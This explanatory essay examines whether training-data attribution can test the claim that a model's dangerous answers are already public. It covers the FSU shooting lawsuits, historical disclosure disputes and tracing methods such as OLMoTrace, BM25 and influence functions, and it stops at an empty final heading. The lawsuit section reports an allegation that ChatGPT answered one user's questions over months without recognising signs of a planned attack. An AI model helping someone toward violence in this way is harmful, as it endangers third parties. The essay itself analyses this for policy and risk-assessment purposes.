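# Using Training-Data Attribution to Test Whether a Model's Dangerous Knowledge Is Already Public

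## The claim that it is all on the internet anyway

When an AI model gives an answer that could help someone do harm, its defenders often respond with the public-availability claim, which is that the same information is already public, so the answer adds no risk. People have made this claim in debates over biological weapons and over whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models, and more recently in response to lawsuits. Training-data attribution, or tracing, is any method that links a model's output to particular documents in the data the model learned from. Because the claim is partly about documents, tracing looks like a way to check it.

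### The Florida State University lawsuits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused man, a student there, has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over advice that she says ChatGPT gave the accused. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said ChatGPT had given factual responses with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that OpenAI also used that sentence after Florida's attorney general announced an investigation, and counts more than 20 suits over harms that plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. Pusateri added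 that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and that the company had given the police information about the suspected account (Observer Local News, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*).

Joshi's lawyers give a different account in their complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). They describe hundreds of chats over several months about loneliness and depression, political extremism, guns and earlier school shootings. Some of the answers they object to are ordinary facts. For example, when the accused man asked when the student union was busiest, ChatGPT gave the weekday lunch hours. The lawyers mainly argue that the questions taken together would have led "any thinking human" to see that an attack was coming, while ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots". They also deny that ChatGPT is a "passive repository" of other people's information, and say its developers designed it to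 do more than a simple internet search. This matters legally because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, and the lawyers argue that OpenAI helps to create the information in ChatGPT's answers.

By late September 2026, OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss the first suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. By late October, OpenAI wanted three suits over the shooting dismissed. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarizes its arguments that chatbots are not liable for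 the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

No ruling on those requests had surfaced by early December. In September, a federal judge ruled on Florida's separate suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, but only to send it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The courts may never consider where ChatGPT's answers came from, because a judge could decide whether software is a product, or whether its maker had a duty to warn, without anyone searching the web for those answers.

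### How a model learns, and why it keeps no list of sources

Tracing an answer to its origin is hard because of the way language models learn. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which at first produce gibberish. Its developers then train it on a pretraining corpus, an enormous body of text that can include web pages, books, scientific papers and online discussions. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, gives the range as "from financial models to fanfiction".

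The training task is to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "To descale a kettle, fill it with water and white vinegar." The model takes the text through "white" as input and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The usual measure of its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gave "vinegar" a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9. At 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The training program calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves them all very slightly, and goes on to the next piece of text.

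This happens an immense number of times over the whole corpus. Many pages about kettles make small changes to the same parameters, which pages about chemistry, tea and plumbing also change. The finished model can explain why vinegar dissolves limescale, perhaps in words that no page contains. Sometimes a model memorizes a passage and repeats it exactly, most often when the passage occurs many times in the corpus. More commonly, the wording of the answer is new, and the content may be new too. Joshi's lawyers make a version of this point when they write that OpenAI programs ChatGPT to learn patterns and "extrapolate from those patterns in new situations".

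This procedure doesn't record which page changed which number. If a user asks a model where it learned about vinegar, the model produces a plausible reference in the same way it produces any other text, and the reference may not exist. A chatbot with a search tool can cite pages it fetched while answering, but these may not be the ones it learned from. The developer may still have the corpus, though, and tracing uses the corpus and the model to work backwards to the pages the model learned from.

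### What a risk assessment compares

Developers and government bodies use misuse risk assessments to estimate how much a model would help someone who means to do harm. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) say in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that this requires a threat model, an account of how the model would contribute to the harm, and a sound way of testing that account. The test needs a comparison because a person without the model still has other sources of help, and assessors care about marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to what would exist without it. Anthropic compares its models with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

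The result can change what a company does. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who were trying to develop weapons. If everything such a model offers is already within those people's reach, the case for the protections mostly disappears. A lot therefore hangs on a claim that people usually make in one sentence. Written out in full, it has four steps:

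1. Everything in the answer is in documents outside the model.
2. The person of concern could reach, find and understand those documents.
3. That person could put them together as well as the model does.
4. So the model adds no risk worth counting.

Premise 1 can be true while premises 2 and 3 are false. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a 1960s knitting machine working again. Premise 1 is true if an old manual, a parts list and a few forum threads together cover everything in the chatbot's answer. Premise 2 may still be false if, for example, the only surviving manual is in Japanese, on a collectors' site that search engines miss. Premise 3 is false if the forum threads contradict each other and an owner with all the documents can't tell which threads apply to this machine, though a retired repairer could. Premises 2 and 3 depend on who is asking, so an assessor has to specify that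 person before testing either premise.

OpenAI asserts premise 1 in its statement about the shooting. The word "broadly" suggests premise 2 as well, since information spread widely over the web is usually easy to find. OpenAI does not address premise 3, which is much closer to the complaint Joshi's lawyers make.

### The case for the claim

The public-availability claim is strongest when it places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict models. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) responded to a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The policy paper argued that some highly capable models are too dangerous to release as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to ban such releases should have to produce two kinds of evidence.

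The first falls under a "principle of substitution", which requires evidence that models provide information people cannot also get easily from the internet, textbooks or videos. If people could use another source "with only a little inconvenience", the model does not contribute to the danger. This principle turns premises 1 to 3 into a demand for evidence from the other side.

The second, the "blocker principle", requires evidence that missing information is what holds people back. If knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of building a biological weapon, and materials, equipment and testing make up the rest, then a model that supplied all the knowledge would remove only 0.1% of the difficulty. 1a3orn compares this with atomic bombs, where controlling refined uranium does more good than censoring physics textbooks. The blocker principle is a separate argument for premise 4, because even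 entirely new information from a model might add little risk if information was never the main obstacle.

The arithmetic is questionable because it treats difficulty as a sum, when a single missing piece can stop a project completely. In that case, the important number is how many people lack only the knowledge, and a percentage of total difficulty does not measure that. Still, the principle reasonably puts the burden of proof on those who think information is the obstacle.

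1a3orn then followed up all the citations about biological risk that could be found in the policy paper, and reported that they amounted to only one experiment without a control group and statements from Anthropic based on data outsiders could not see. Anthropic had said that experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. 1a3orn pointed out that readers could not tell what the models had added without a comparison to what the experts could find in 150 hours on the internet.

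One of the disputed statements directly contradicts premise 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that some steps toward biological harm involve knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that models at the time could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. 1a3orn objected that Amodei gave no evidence for his conclusion. A search through documents could help to settle this disagreement, at least.

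Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published studies a year later and reached a similar conclusion. They judged that the publicly available models did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack over internet access alone, since no study that made the comparison had found a statistically significant difference. They cited a US national commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models gave no new information "beyond what is already available on the internet". They also made a version of the blocker argument, that information comes early in a long chain of steps that later requires materials, laboratories and trained people. But they noted that some of the researchers had called their results exploratory and had not ruled out that more capable models would help more.

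Both pieces concern the models of 2023 and 2024, and their findings no longer describe what models can do, though their argument for comparing models with the internet has held up better. In Anthropic's later trials, people planning with Claude 4 models scored much higher than people with only the internet.

### The reply

The usual answer to the claim concedes most of premise 1 and disputes the next two. Anthropic writes that the internet "is cluttered with contradictory and misleading information", and a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck in a complicated and unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced model might both pick out the reliable information and answer follow-up questions. The owner of the knitting machine can tell the model which needle is dropping stitches and get an answer about that needle, which the manual cannot provide even if it is public.

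In 2023, OpenAI did not think that information was harmless just because it was public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* quotes the safety document that the company published with GPT-4 that year. The document listed the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" as a key driver of risk. This saved users research time and gave them the information in a form that non-experts could understand. OpenAI's position then need not conflict with its later statement about the shooting, because the hours when a student union fills up are not difficult to find.

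The *Bulletin* article is skeptical of the alarm over AI and biological weapons. It argues that much of the relevant information, perhaps all of it, is already open to anyone with "above average search capabilities". That qualification matters because it leaves out people who search no better than average, and they may be the people an assessor is worried about.

1a3orn had also encountered this reply in a 2023 review. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* argues that models, unlike search engines, can combine sources and build on what a user already knows, but it concedes that how much better they are than search engines is an open question. Both sides therefore accept that a model saves some trouble, and they disagree about whether that trouble is "a little inconvenience" or enough to have made a novice give up. Measuring this requires people to attempt a task, some with a model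 and some without, because no collection of documents can show how much a model helps.

A smaller part of Anthropic's reply does bear on premise 1. The company says that a model may be a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge". Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A model that has such knowledge may have learned it from a document that few people would ever come across, such as a forum thread where a technician once mentioned it in passing. Or perhaps the model worked it out from other things it had learned, and no document contains it.

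Tracing can be used to tell those two cases apart, but premise 1 is the only one of the four that it tests directly. If a search of the training data finds public documents that together state or imply everything in an answer, premise 1 holds for that answer. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a document, or the right page may be on the web but not in the corpus. Tracing gives only hints about premises 2 and 3. For example, an answer that appears whole on one popular page takes a reader less effort to get than one scattered over forty technical papers. In the Florida case, a trace might well lead to a page about the lunchtime rush at the student union, but it would not address the allegation that ChatGPT answered one troubled user's questions for months without connecting them.

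## What counts as publicly available

When people say that information is public, they may mean any of five things:

1. The document exists: someone wrote the information down and a copy survives.
2. Anyone may lawfully reach it, for instance by clicking a link or visiting a library.
3. Someone who does not know of the document could find it.
4. A non-expert could understand it.
5. A reader could tell it from the wrong versions around it.

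Suppose a museum conservator wrote a report in 1988 on how to re-cover the bellows of a harmonium, a small pump organ. The museum later put a scan on its website, where anyone may read it. But the pages are handwritten and the file name is only a catalog number, so an owner who searches for "harmonium bellows leaking" will not find it. If a friend sends her the link, she will find that the conservator wrote for colleagues and never explained what a gusset is. She will also have watched several popular videos that recommend white wood glue. The conservator warns against that glue because the next repairer can't get it off, and the owner has no way of knowing who is right.

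Now suppose a hobbyist types the report out and posts it on a busy forum. The owner finds it by searching, though the wording is as hard to follow as before and the videos still contradict it. The information is the same, but a stranger is much more likely to come across it.

A document can also be easy to find but unlawful to read, like a pirated repair manual. Companies and lawyers often use "public" to mean lawfully accessible, but lawful access probably matters least for risk, since a person planning an attack will not worry about copyright.

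Premise 1 of the public-availability claim concerns only whether the documents exist. The other four meanings of "publicly available" matter for premises 2 and 3. Looking at a document is usually enough for an assessor to settle whether it exists and whether access to it is lawful. The remaining meanings depend on who the reader is. For example, a professional organ restorer would know about the glue.

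### The training corpus and the public web

When tracing works, it leads to a document in the pretraining corpus. Developers train on a good deal of material that the public cannot get, so finding a document there does not prove that the information is public.

The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must report separately on publicly available datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data, which AI models generate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data in all five categories. The public datasets include Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI also has partnerships that may give it "non-publicly available content, such as archives and metadata", and it obtained private datasets from other companies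 that it does not name. It trained the model on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, and on material that experienced professionals created to represent their work.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, similarly describes users' chats with its Gemini apps and private datasets, none of them publicly known, on educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics.

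Books reach a training corpus by several routes. Anthropic's *Model training notice* mentions physical texts and datasets that the company buys or gets from businesses. The AI Governance Handbook's *Copyright & IP* describes a June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case involving books that Anthropic had bought and copies from pirate libraries. The judge held that training on the lawfully acquired books was fair use, but did not extend this to the pirated copies. Other people can also buy or borrow the books that Anthropic bought, so those books are public in that sense. A pirated copy may be free to anyone online, but downloading it is unlawful.

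It is harder to establish how paywalled journal articles enter training data. OpenAI says its crawler, the program that collects web pages, is not designed to get around paywalls. A subscription-only article would therefore have to come from a deal with the publisher, a private dataset, or a copy posted elsewhere. Neither OpenAI nor Google names any journals.

Private material matters a great deal for tacit knowledge. Suppose a harmonium restorer complains to a chatbot about a glue that failed after two damp winters, and the developer trains its next model on the conversation. That model may then contain information found in no public document. A completely successful trace could lead to the conversation and so count against the claim that the information is public.

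Synthetic data adds another step to the tracing. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and it uses specialized models to produce more where training data is scarce. If a trace ends at a machine-written page, the older model may have learned the information from a public website or a private dataset, worked it out, or made it up. Finding out would require tracing the older model as well.

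Pages can also disappear after a developer has copied them. OpenAI says it collected its crawled material from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, long enough for many sites to have closed. Governments sometimes remove documents on purpose. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, a January 2002 New York Times story about declassified papers on biological weapons led to the removal of many thousands of declassified documents from public access. If a developer copied a page before it disappeared, the model may become the easiest remaining way to get its contents.

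Some public pages are also missing from the corpus. Website owners can tell crawlers to stay out, and both OpenAI and Google filter what they collect for safety. Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because OpenAI lists kinds of websites without naming any, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings under a California law as equally general. Even a perfect trace would therefore only supply a candidate document, and someone would still have to check whether the public could get it, and when.

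### The hydrogen bomb article

People argued about public sources long before language models existed. In early 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He said all of it came from unclassified sources, but the US government sued to stop the magazine from printing it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren recorded the editors' argument that the material was already public and "readily available to any diligent seeker". The government replied that some of the information was public, but the core of the article had never appeared in print. It also claimed the power to censor information that was already public if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous enough. This second argument would apply even if everything in the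 article came from public sources.

Judge Warren sided with the government and blocked publication, mainly because the article contained concepts that he could not find in the public literature. He accepted that some of the information was in scattered public sources. But those sources suggested several possible designs, and none correctly described the one that the United States used. Even a diligent searcher would have had no good way to choose among them.

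Judge Warren also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to "recognize relevant, as opposed to irrelevant, information" for the article. He mentioned G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, something hardly any other reader could have done.

Warren worried that the article would help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends. A wrong idea could hold up even a country that already had the necessary industry. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and a team of scientists.

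According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator during the injunction and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then printed a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped the case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

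According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the government also admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of equally sensitive documents and put them on public library shelves. Anyone could have read them, though officials do not seem to have realized they were there.

Public availability decided the case only after newspapers had published the information prominently. The argument that the information was already public had failed in March, when the sources were scattered. Because the government dropped the case, the appeals court never ruled on whether Warren had been right about those sources.

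### The milk paper and the Iraqi archive

In 2005 the US health department objected to a paper that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish. In it, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modeled what would happen if terrorists poisoned the country's milk supply. Health officials called the paper a blueprint for terrorists. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal delayed the paper to consider the objections and then published it without substantive changes.

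The academy's president, Bruce Alberts, defended the decision in an editorial. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill* quotes Alberts as writing that anything in the paper important to a terrorist was already "immediately available to anyone" with web access. This is a strong version of the claim, because "immediately" means the information is easy to find as well as public. Alberts also argued that the paper would help the country defend itself.

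Those two arguments partly conflict, because a paper with nothing new in it would not help defenders either. They are compatible if the individual facts were public and the paper's new contribution was to calculate how bad an attack could be and which safeguards would reduce the damage. In that case, what matters is whether the calculation would help an attacker, and nobody can determine that from a list of public sources.

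The health department still opposed publication despite the claim that the information was already available. Its spokesman said the department could not block the release because the data were not classified. So the claim may have helped the journal decide, but the law settled the dispute, and nobody had to show that an ordinary person could find the facts online. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that journals needed "real guidelines" for judging such papers.

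In March 2006 the US government began posting online documents that its forces had captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress had pressed for this, hoping to "leverage the Internet" to find new evidence of the dangers Saddam Hussein had posed before the war, according to Physics Today's *US posts nuclear primer on the web* (2006). The idea was that many readers would find things that a smaller number of officials had missed.

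Kerr's *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* describes how the archive closed. In April the head of a UN inspection body raised concerns about a file on chemical weapons, and officials took it down about a week later. In November the New York Times reported that other documents could help someone develop nuclear weapons, and the intelligence director's office suspended access to the whole site. The office had warned at the start that it had not determined whether the documents were accurate or authentic, so anyone who found a weapons document there would have had to judge whether to believe it.

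The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, was skeptical of the alarm. It replied that the basics of nuclear weapons had long been public and that calling such documents "cookbooks" grossly exaggerated their usefulness. But it also said that it does not publish detailed blueprints of working nuclear weapons, even though people can find them in the public domain.

The archive had been open for more than seven months, and closing it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The documents had indisputably been public, but that did not settle the disagreement over whether they gave a weapon builder anything that was missing from older public sources.

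### Practical obscurity

American law uses the term "practical obscurity" for information that is officially public but hard to get. The government used the phrase in the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for any criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had been linked to organized crime by state investigators. The journalists argued that Medico's privacy interest was close to zero because arrests and convictions are usually in public court records.

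The justices disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. They reasoned that if the FBI's summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed to use the Freedom of Information Act to get one. They also recognized that a compilation can affect someone's privacy more than the same records do when they are scattered.

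The decision interprets a privacy exemption in one statute and does not govern chatbots. Still, the justices' comparison fits chatbots well, because a user can ask in one place for information that would otherwise take a long search to find.

Press advocates have never liked the decision. *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), an article in the Reporters Committee's magazine, The News Media & The Law, says practical obscurity seems "almost quaint" when all sorts of information are available at the touch of a button. It also describes an odd consequence of the decision, in which an appeals court refused a man's request for documents he had obtained from the government years earlier, partly because he had not shown that they were still freely available. For the other side, the article quotes Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a think tank, who said that people "have privacy because we have practical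 obscurity".

The critics are right that obscurity is weak protection, because it lasts only as long as searching is difficult. In 1989, the difficulty was having to travel between courthouses. Search engines have since removed most of that work for anything online, and a model adds little when it finds a page that a search engine already makes easy to find.

Obscurity also protects privacy better than it prevents weapons attacks. A man benefits a lot if 99 of every 100 curious neighbors never find his criminal record, but if obscurity stops 99 of 100 people who want to cause a disaster, the one who remains may be enough. That person is likely to be unusually skilled or persistent, though, and would get less from a chatbot than the others. Someone worried mainly about novices therefore has reason to care about even a weak obstacle, since it stops novices.

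### Deciding what to make available

These disputes were all about documents that someone had already written or posted. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening earlier, when scientists are about to create the data. It focuses on a narrow set of new data on viruses that could help AI models design more dangerous viruses. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent such uses of AI.

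The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. At the second level, data providers would manage and log access. Higher levels would require providers to check users' identities and then approve their planned work, and the highest would add screening in advance. For the most sensitive data, researchers would run their programs on a secure system and take away only results that had passed a check.

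This proposal treats availability as a choice. A developer who says its model's answer was already public may be right, but the information is public because a laboratory, journal or funder decided to release it. The proposal covers only new data, so it does not affect files already on the web.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the proposal's authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it "where no one can track who downloads it". Pannu added that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some developers guess and voluntarily leave viral data out of training. Axios notes that even if a developer leaves the data out, someone else can train the finished model further on any that remain on the web.

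The objections from open science are serious, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede several of them. Open data speed up discovery and let other scientists check results. The US National Institutes of Health already restricts access to human genetic data, and its committees can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or seem aimed at research the committee dislikes, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Their proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and an independent board to write the rules. Secure computer systems are expensive, so the proposal asks Congress to pay for one that small laboratories could use.

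Outbreaks are a harder problem because researchers need to share data quickly when a new virus is spreading. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone would have to decide whether an outbreak qualifies, and a delay of days may matter. The security case for restricting data is also strongest when a virus has just been shown to spread. For the restrictions to work, other countries would have to adopt similar rules, since a file that one laboratory posts openly is available everywhere.

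The levels also depend on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs data closely related to a task to become good at it, so that restricting the most sensitive data would restrict the most dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that some models already manage with more basic data, and that the levels would need revision if this became common. A model that could work out the restricted facts from unrestricted ones would have that knowledge even if nobody had made it public.

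## How an answer is traced to training documents

An investigator has to search the training data to find out whether a model took a fact from a document or worked it out. "Tracing" an answer can mean any of three procedures. Verbatim matching finds where the same words occur. Retrieval finds documents with the same content, whatever their wording. Influence methods estimate which documents made the model give the answer. A web page found by one of these procedures may be good evidence for some purposes but useless for others.

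Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested tracing on 5,415 simple facts about people, places and organizations. One of the prompts they give as an illustration is "Carleton College is located in the following country:", which a model should complete with "USA". Suppose a model answers with the full sentence "Carleton College is located in the USA", and its corpus includes three invented documents:

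- a college page: "Carleton College is a private college in Minnesota, USA."
- a list: "Grinnell College is located in the USA. Oberlin College is located in the USA."
- a university page: "Carleton University is located in Ottawa, Canada."

Only the college page contains the answer, but each method treats the three documents differently.

### Matching the words

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds text in a model's answer that appears verbatim in its training data. The institute publishes this data along with its OLMo language models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMOTRACE* how the tool searches all the training data of one OLMo model, about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

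Reading all of that text for each phrase would be far too slow, so the developers sort it in advance. They take the text that starts at every position in the corpus and list these starting points alphabetically. This puts all passages that begin with "Carleton College" next to each other. To look up a phrase, the program opens the list in the middle, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats this with the half where the phrase would be. About 40 rounds are enough to search trillions of tokens. If the phrase is missing, the program checks the entries just before and after where it would have been. One of them must share the longest opening with the phrase, so a single lookup finds the longest match that begins at the phrase's first word.

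OLMoTrace uses this index in five steps:

1. From each token in the answer, it finds the longest run of text that occurs word for word in the training data. A run may not continue past a period or line break, or cut a word in half. The program discards any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, roughly one for every 20 tokens in the answer. This favors long runs and unusual words.
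3. It fetches up to 10 documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the model's answer together.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. For many of the documents, the user can then click through to the address of the original web page, which helps them check whether the public can read the page.

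In the Carleton example, "Carleton College is" matches the college page, and "College is located in the USA" matches the list. OLMoTrace would keep only one of these matches from such a short answer. In a longer answer, it might keep both. Because they overlap, it would then merge them and highlight the whole sentence, even though no document contains that sentence. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes this side effect of merging.

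Matches often begin and end in odd places. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses an answer about the singer Celine Dion as an example, and one of the matches is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". A document with that string probably gives Dion's birthplace, but a reader would have to open it to be sure.

The method also misses paraphrases. If the corpus said only that Carleton "is an American college", an exact search for the model's sentence would not find that document. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) reports this weakness in its own index, which works similarly. Code has the same problem, since a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming breaks one long match into short fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

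Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer, or as evidence or a citation for it. They think documents with the same wording probably influenced the model, but they call this a heuristic, and OLMoTrace does not test it. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model may have learned it from all of them or from none of the 10 the user sees.

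### Searching for the content

With retrieval, an investigator treats the question and answer as a search query and looks for documents on the same subject. The standard keyword method is BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. (OLMoTrace uses it in step 5, but only to sort documents it has already found.) BM25 gives a document this score, added up over the words *w* in the query:

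score = Σ rarity(*w*) × *f* / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *k* and *b* are constants, often about 1.2 and 0.75. The usual formula for rarity is ln(1 + (*N* − *m* + 0.5) / (*m* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *m* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has a rarity of 9.2, and a word found in half of them has a rarity of 0.7.

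The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before. In a document of average length, ten mentions of a word add only about twice as much as one. The length term stops long documents from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Carleton" has a rarity of 8, that "College", "located" and "USA" have 2 each, and that the small words have 0. Counting each word once and ignoring length, the college page scores 12, the university page 10 and the list 6. BM25 ranks the right document first, but the university page comes a close second because it contains the rare word, even though it is about a different institution in a different country. Someone therefore still has to read the results. Chang and colleagues had too many passages to read, so they used another language model to judge whether each one supported the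 fact.

Embedding search is meant to find documents that share a query's meaning even if they use different words. A separate model, trained for this purpose, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, giving texts with similar meanings similar lists. Chang and colleagues used a model called Gecko, whose lists have 768 numbers. The program compares the query's list with each document's, usually by the angle between them, and returns the documents with the closest lists. This could find a page about "a liberal arts school in Northfield, Minnesota" that never uses the word "Carleton". But a page that contradicts the query, such as one that wrongly places the college in Canada, might also rank highly because it is about the same subject.

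Neither BM25 nor embedding search uses the internals of the model that gave the answer, so both would return the same documents even if the model had never trained on them. This limits their use for finding where the model learned something, but it is convenient for testing whether information is public. An investigator can run the same search on the open web or a library catalog without the developer's cooperation, and find public documents missing from the training corpus.

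### Estimating what a document did to the model

Influence methods are based on a hypothetical in which the developers retrain the model without one document. The document's leave-one-out effect is the change this would cause in the model's error on the answer. The error is −ln *p*, as in training, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to "USA". If leaving out a document lowered *p* from 0.5 to 0.4, the error would rise from 0.693 to 0.916, an effect of 0.223. A positive effect means that the document helped produce the answer.

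Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every document, which would mean more than 3 billion runs for the OLMo model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics into deep learning. An influence function is a formula that estimates a document's influence without retraining the model. For a document *d* and a question with its answer *q*, it is:

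leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

- *n* is the number of training documents.
- *L*(*d*) is the trained model's error on the document, and *L*(*q*) is its error on the answer, given the question.
- ∇*L*, the gradient, is a list with one number for each parameter in the model. Each number gives how fast the error rises as that parameter increases.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a square table with a row and a column for each parameter. It describes the curvature of the average training error, meaning how its slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves.
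- *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of that table, which undoes multiplication by *H*.
- The symbol ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that the program can multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This sum is called a dot product.

The formula comes from slightly changing how much the document counts. Suppose training has reached the lowest possible average error, where the slope is zero for every parameter. Giving document *d* a little extra weight, ε, moves that lowest point. To bring the slopes back to zero, the parameters must shift by −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*d*) for each unit of ε. Removing the document is the same as setting ε to −1/*n*, so the parameters shift by *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*d*)/*n*. Multiplying that shift by ∇*L*(*q*) gives the change in the error on the answer.

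Koh and Liang describe *H*⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training data. A single document cannot move the parameters far in a direction that would make the model much worse on other documents, but it can have more influence in a direction that hardly affects the model's performance on them.

Suppose the Carleton model has only two parameters, the gradient for the answer is (2, 1), and *H* has a curvature of 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. Multiplying a gradient by *H*⁻¹ then divides its first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The gradients for the documents are in the table, and all these numbers are invented.

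| Document | Gradient | Plain dot product | With *H*⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| College page | (3, 1) | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 | 2×3/4 + 1×1 = 2.5 |
| List | (1, 3) | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 2×1/4 + 1×3 = 3.5 |
| University page | (−2, −1) | 2×(−2) + 1×(−1) = −5 | 2×(−2)/4 + 1×(−1) = −2 |

The college page has the highest plain dot product, but the list scores higher once the calculation includes curvature. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, removing the list would raise the error on the answer by 3.5/1,000, or 0.0035. That would lower the probability of "USA" from 0.5 to about 0.498. The university page has a negative score, so removing it would make "USA" slightly more likely.

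### Making the calculation feasible

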